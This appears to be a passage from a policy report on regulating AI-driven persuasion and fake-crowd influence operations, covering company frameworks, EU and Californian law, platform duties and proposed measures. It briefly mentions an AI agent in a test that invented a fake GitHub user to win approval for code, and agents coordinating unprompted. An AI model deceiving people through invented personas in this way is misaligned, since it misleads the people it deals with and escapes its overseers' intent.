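Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Google's own threshold for manipulation in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably cause severe harm on a large scale. Before releasing such a model, Google would have to judge that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

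The company calls this threshold exploratory. For models that reach it, Google recommends less protection against theft than for models that greatly speed up AI research. It argues that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself, so the benefits of stricter security wouldn't justify the harm to innovation. The claim about slower harm has some support, because persuasion fades over months. The claim that society can defend itself is weaker, because platforms removed very different shares of the fake accounts in the Riga test.

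Google DeepMind (2026) says it tests for manipulation by recording people's attitudes, randomly assigning them to talk to an AI model or to a comparison group without AI, and then measuring their attitudes and behaviour again. The tests cover both how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it.

The framework also lets Google consider what other companies have released. If their models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release would add little risk. This is reasonable for one company, but every company could use the same argument about the others.

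### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In 2023, the first version of OpenAI's framework for severe risks included persuasion as a risk category. The highest level was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

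The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI writes that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria and that many of the problems it raises need solutions from society as a whole.

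The evidence supports part of this reasoning, since propaganda is old and most of the effect of a conversation fades. But experiments with tens of thousands of people have shown that persuasion can be measured. A temporary change of opinion can also do permanent harm, because a voter who changes her mind back a month after an election can't vote again. The definition of severity matters most, since a campaign that swung an election would not count as severe unless it led to mass casualties or enormous losses.

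*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI didn't even keep persuasion as a "research category", its label for risks that need more study. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher and the lead author of the paper on personhood credentials, objected that the framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2025).

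OpenAI has since listed harmful manipulation as a risk again, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote to comply with EU and Californian law. This framework mentions influence operations, election interference and "other coordinated campaigns", so it comes closer to describing a swarm than the EU code does. The older framework remains in use alongside it.

However, the new framework sets no risk levels for manipulation, though it does for hacking, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. That is hard to reconcile with the EU code, which requires a full assessment before release. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for influence operations, because they depend on accounts and audiences that a laboratory test can't reproduce. But monitoring can't show how persuasive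 a model is before the public starts using it.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act also restricts what people do with AI, whatever the size of the model. Since February 2025 it has banned some manipulative uses. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
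- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

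The 40 agents in the bus fare example would clearly meet the second condition, because they pose as residents. The third and fourth would be much harder to prove. An experiment can show that a campaign changed behaviour on average, but a regulator investigating a real campaign has no control group. It is also unclear whether being misled into attending a council meeting is a significant harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* add that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly, because the fines are so high. The ban is probably more useful against a chatbot that talks someone into financial ruin than against a group of agents that slightly shifts many people's views.

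Under the same guidelines, AI companies should build in safeguards against misuse they can reasonably foresee, and should forbid banned uses in their contracts. The ban also applies to developers of free and open-source systems, though they can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

The AI Act's transparency rules are newer. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* describes four duties, some for providers, who supply AI systems, and others for deployers, who use them in their work. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the EU changed one of the dates in a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026.

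| Duty | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise it | Providers | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
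| Disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

All four duties now apply in full. A separate code on labelling AI content is voluntary, but companies that ignore the four duties risk fines of up to 3% of turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) says the Commission's final guidance specifically addresses AI agents. An earlier draft gave social media bots as an example of systems that must disclose what they are.

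Covert operators won't obey a rule that requires their agents to announce themselves, but the rule could help authorities act against a company in Europe that sells fake supporters. They would only have to show that the company hid its use of AI, not that anybody changed their mind. The French agency LKM, for example, would now have to disclose AI-generated articles about politics unless a person reviewed them and somebody took editorial responsibility. A firm could try to use that exception by having an employee glance at each article.

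The man who publishes 50 AI-written posts against the fare rise probably has no duty to label them, because the Act exempts deployers whose use is purely personal. This exemption would allow some unlabelled astroturfing, for example if he posted under 50 false names, but it also means ordinary people don't have to worry about a fine whenever AI helps them write about politics.

The machine-readable marks could help a platform find AI-written posts, but they don't reveal who is behind an account. They also work poorly in short comments, because a hidden statistical pattern can only be detected in a long enough text. A platform also can't use them to tell a swarm from the many honest people who use AI to improve their writing.

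### California's bot law

California's Senate Bill 1001, a disclosure law passed in 2018, took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in California into thinking it is human, when the aim is to deceive them about the content of a message and so sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

The law defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all or nearly all automated. It covers only websites and apps with at least 10 million monthly American visitors, and it doesn't require those platforms to look for bots.

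These definitions leave out much of what AI agents can now do. An operator could argue that an account isn't a bot if an employee regularly writes some of its posts. The law also wouldn't cover an agent that sends comments to an air pollution regulator, or a fake resident who opposes a bus fare rise that isn't on the ballot. Nor would it cover the fake GitHub user in the UK AI Security Institute's test, which sought approval for a piece of code rather than trying to influence a vote or a sale.

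The law's requirement of an intention to deceive is narrow, but it avoids restricting harmless bots, such as one that posts weather reports under a joke name. A broader law would cover more deception, but would also need more exceptions for parody, art and automated accounts that nobody would mistake for a person.

### Company rules can be stricter than the law

AI companies can forbid uses that governments allow. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans creating campaign messages at scale, automating outreach to voters and choosing which people get which message. It also bans public-facing campaign chatbots and astroturfing, including fake comments. The bans still apply if a person reviews the messages before they go out. Campaigns may still use OpenAI's models for research, administration and speeches that a person will deliver.

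OpenAI's policy covers coordinated campaigning more fully than the laws above, but it doesn't distinguish between honest and deceptive persuasion. Even the Wisconsin chatbot that told voters it was a virtual assistant would have broken the current policy if it had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI says its limits are meant to give society more time to adapt.

A company's ban on using its AI model for campaigning mainly hurts campaigns that can't afford staff. A well-funded candidate can hire people to write to voters, while a candidate with two volunteers loses a cheap way to do it. Campaigns can also switch to a provider with looser rules or an open-weight model, so one company's ban may lead them to change models without changing what they do.

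### What platforms must do

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives researchers access to large platforms' data, also makes those platforms responsible for how people misuse them. Each platform must assess every year whether its service endangers elections and public debate, including the risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation. It must then reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine a platform that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

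The Commission has used these powers in two cases relevant to fake crowds. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, amid allegations of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The Commission then began investigating whether TikTok had done enough to limit risks to elections. A year later it fined X €120 million, partly because X sold "verified" badges without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts.

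The DSA doesn't ban bots or require platforms to remove a particular share of fake accounts. Companies therefore don't have to delete every account that a detector flags, many of which would belong to real people, but weak enforcement is also harder to challenge. In the Riga test, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube were large enough to have a duty under the DSA to reduce risks. On average they removed about 40% of the fake accounts within five weeks, while Bluesky, which was too small to have that duty, removed 55%. The duty hasn't led to consistent removal, but the comparison can't show what the law achieved because nobody knows how many accounts the five would have removed without it.

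In the article republished by Stuff, Menczer proposes that platforms stop paying people for engagement from fake accounts. This would leave everyone free to post, so it would restrict speech much less than deleting accounts. It might deter operators who run fake crowds for advertising money, but it would do little against those backed by a government or political client.

### Who is speaking, and who checks

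Some older laws concern who is speaking rather than the technology they use. American law bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence US elections and requires people doing political work for foreign interests to register. A grand jury indicted the Internet Research Agency for allegedly conspiring to obstruct the agencies that enforce such rules. But the accused Russians never stood trial, so these laws better deter people who live or do business in the United States.

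Since October 2025, EU law has required political advertisements to name who paid for them. It also bans advertising by sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before an election. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU rather than comply, so honest campaigns lost a way to reach voters. The law doesn't cover unpaid posts by fake accounts.

Such rules depend on identifying who is really speaking, and the US government has withdrawn from much of that work. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared warnings with technology companies. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. Menczer writes that the government has also cut funding for research on influence campaigns.

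One argument for the withdrawal is that it protects free speech. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said the State Department's office had worked to silence Americans. Critics had long complained that officials who warned platforms about foreign propaganda were also pressing them to remove lawful posts by citizens. The Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit about such pressure in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether officials had broken the law.

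A government could respond to this complaint by limiting what its officials may ask platforms to do. For instance, officials could give a platform technical evidence that a foreign service controls an account without asking it to remove any opinion. Closing the offices leaves more of the work to AI companies, platforms and researchers, none of whom have an intelligence agency's sources. American intelligence agencies were still following foreign plans for the 2026 midterms, though.

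### Anonymous speech

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio opposing a proposed school tax. She signed some of them "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In 1995 the US Supreme Court ruled in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* that the constitution protects anonymous campaign literature of this kind.

McIntyre was one person writing as a group, which an operator with many personas does on a much larger scale. The court accepted that states may punish fraud, so the ruling doesn't settle how far an American law could go against someone with 1,000 false accounts. But a law requiring everyone to post about politics under their real name would almost certainly fail in court. It would also expose people whose employer, family or government might punish them for their opinions.

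Limiting the number of accounts would do less damage than banning anonymity. A personhood credential could let McIntyre post without her name but stop her from posing as 1,000 parents. A limit would still affect people with good reasons for a second account, such as a teacher who keeps her political views separate from her work.

Laws about what people may say would be a poor substitute. A ban on false claims wouldn't cover the many posts in a fake crowd that are true or are opinions, and it would give officials power over political argument.

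### Proposals from November 2026

Three prominent proposals appeared in November, all addressing the risks of advanced AI in general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation for the leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

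None of these measures specifically addresses persuasion or influence operations. A compulsory risk assessment could cover them, but only if the law named manipulation as a risk, as the EU code does. The plan is more relevant to AI agents that coordinate without anyone telling them to. Before a company relied on a model for its own research, its internal evaluators could look for behaviour like that of the agent that invented a GitHub user. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would be shaping the rules to suit themselves.

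On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

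Neither promise is specific to persuasion, but shared alerts could help investigators if the signatories counted an influence operation as a serious incident. An AI company could then warn others about an operator who had moved from its model to theirs. The Call would be more useful for this if the largest platforms took part, but Meta and Google did not sign, and neither did the United States or China.

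On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His proposal is broad enough to include manipulation but doesn't commit countries to any rule about it. Governments that run influence operations would be among those negotiating the framework.

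By contrast, Schroeder and colleagues write specifically about AI swarms in their January article. They favour practical measures at several points over relying on companies to comply voluntarily.

### Four options compared

Many of these laws and proposals rely on one of four measures. The table describes how each might work if a government required it.

| Measure | What it would hinder | What it would miss | Main cost |
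|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Unusually persuasive or deceptive new models | Small open-weight models, and crowds run on ordinary ones | Delay, and pressure to make models less informative |
| Limits on mass account creation | Large fake crowds | Operations that use few accounts, real supporters or established media | More checks, and fewer legitimate second accounts |
| Human sign-off for mass contact | Autonomous swarms and unsupervised campaign chatbots | Operations in which a person already approves the messages | Labour, especially for small campaigns |
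| Incident reporting | Operators who move between companies after a ban | Operations on private computers | Users' privacy, and the risk of false accusations |

Paying 2,000 people £12 an hour for a 20-minute test of one-to-one persuasion costs £8,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. Testing a fake crowd would be much harder, because researchers can't release one on an unsuspecting public and simulated audiences don't reliably behave like people.

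It is also unclear how a company should respond to a high score. If AI persuades mainly by giving people a lot of information, making a model less persuasive could also make it worse at explaining things. Requiring models to be accurate is a more promising safeguard, at least against false conspiracy theories.

Limits on accounts would most hinder operations like the one aimed at Malaysia, which had many fake accounts but no known audience. They would barely have affected the operations that spread furthest, which relied mainly on established media or real employees. The case for limits is stronger for petitions and public consultations, where officials count how many people take part. Using the checks only there would also let people keep posting anonymously elsewhere.

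Human sign-off might not take much staff time. Vector Political sent 2.5 million messages in about half a year. Approving each one would take more than 10,000 hours at 15 seconds a message, but a person usually writes the opening text, so a single approval could cover all the copies. If 25,000 voters then received five AI-written replies each, checking those replies at the same rate would take about 520 hours, or roughly three months of one person's working time.

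Requiring human sign-off would bring back somebody who could refuse to send a message, or could tell a journalist about it. But a person who approves a reply every 15 seconds may soon stop reading the replies. Sign-off would also have stopped few of the operations that companies have exposed, because people were already directing them. The requirement would matter more if autonomous swarms became common, though their operators would have little reason to obey it.

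An incident reporting rule could require companies to report every operation above a certain size in a common format. Researchers could then count these operations and follow operators from one company to another, without depending on which cases companies chose to publish. Reporting wouldn't directly stop an operation.

Existing reporting rules are poorly suited to AI influence operations. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. An influence operation fits neither category, though it might count as a breach of fundamental rights, for which the code allows 15 days. Californian law defines catastrophic risk mainly by thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in financial losses. Thousands of forged comments could defeat a regulation without meeting either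 threshold. A useful rule would need a measure suited to politics, such as the number of false identities used or whether the operation targeted an election or a consultation.

Someone also has to receive the reports, and the national government is a poor choice if it is running the operation, as the case in Mali suggests can happen with surveillance. Officials could also learn from the reports which citizens a company suspects, including people a detector has flagged by mistake. An independent body that removed users' names before sharing the data would reduce both dangers, but it would need money and legal protection against the governments it might embarrass.

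Open-weight models weaken all these measures except limits on accounts, which apply whichever model wrote the posts. A government could restrict the release of new open-weight models, but existing copies would keep working. Restrictions would also affect people with good reasons for needing these models. Hackenburg and colleagues used them to study how training makes AI more persuasive, and a dissident who runs one on her own computer leaves no company records for her government to demand.
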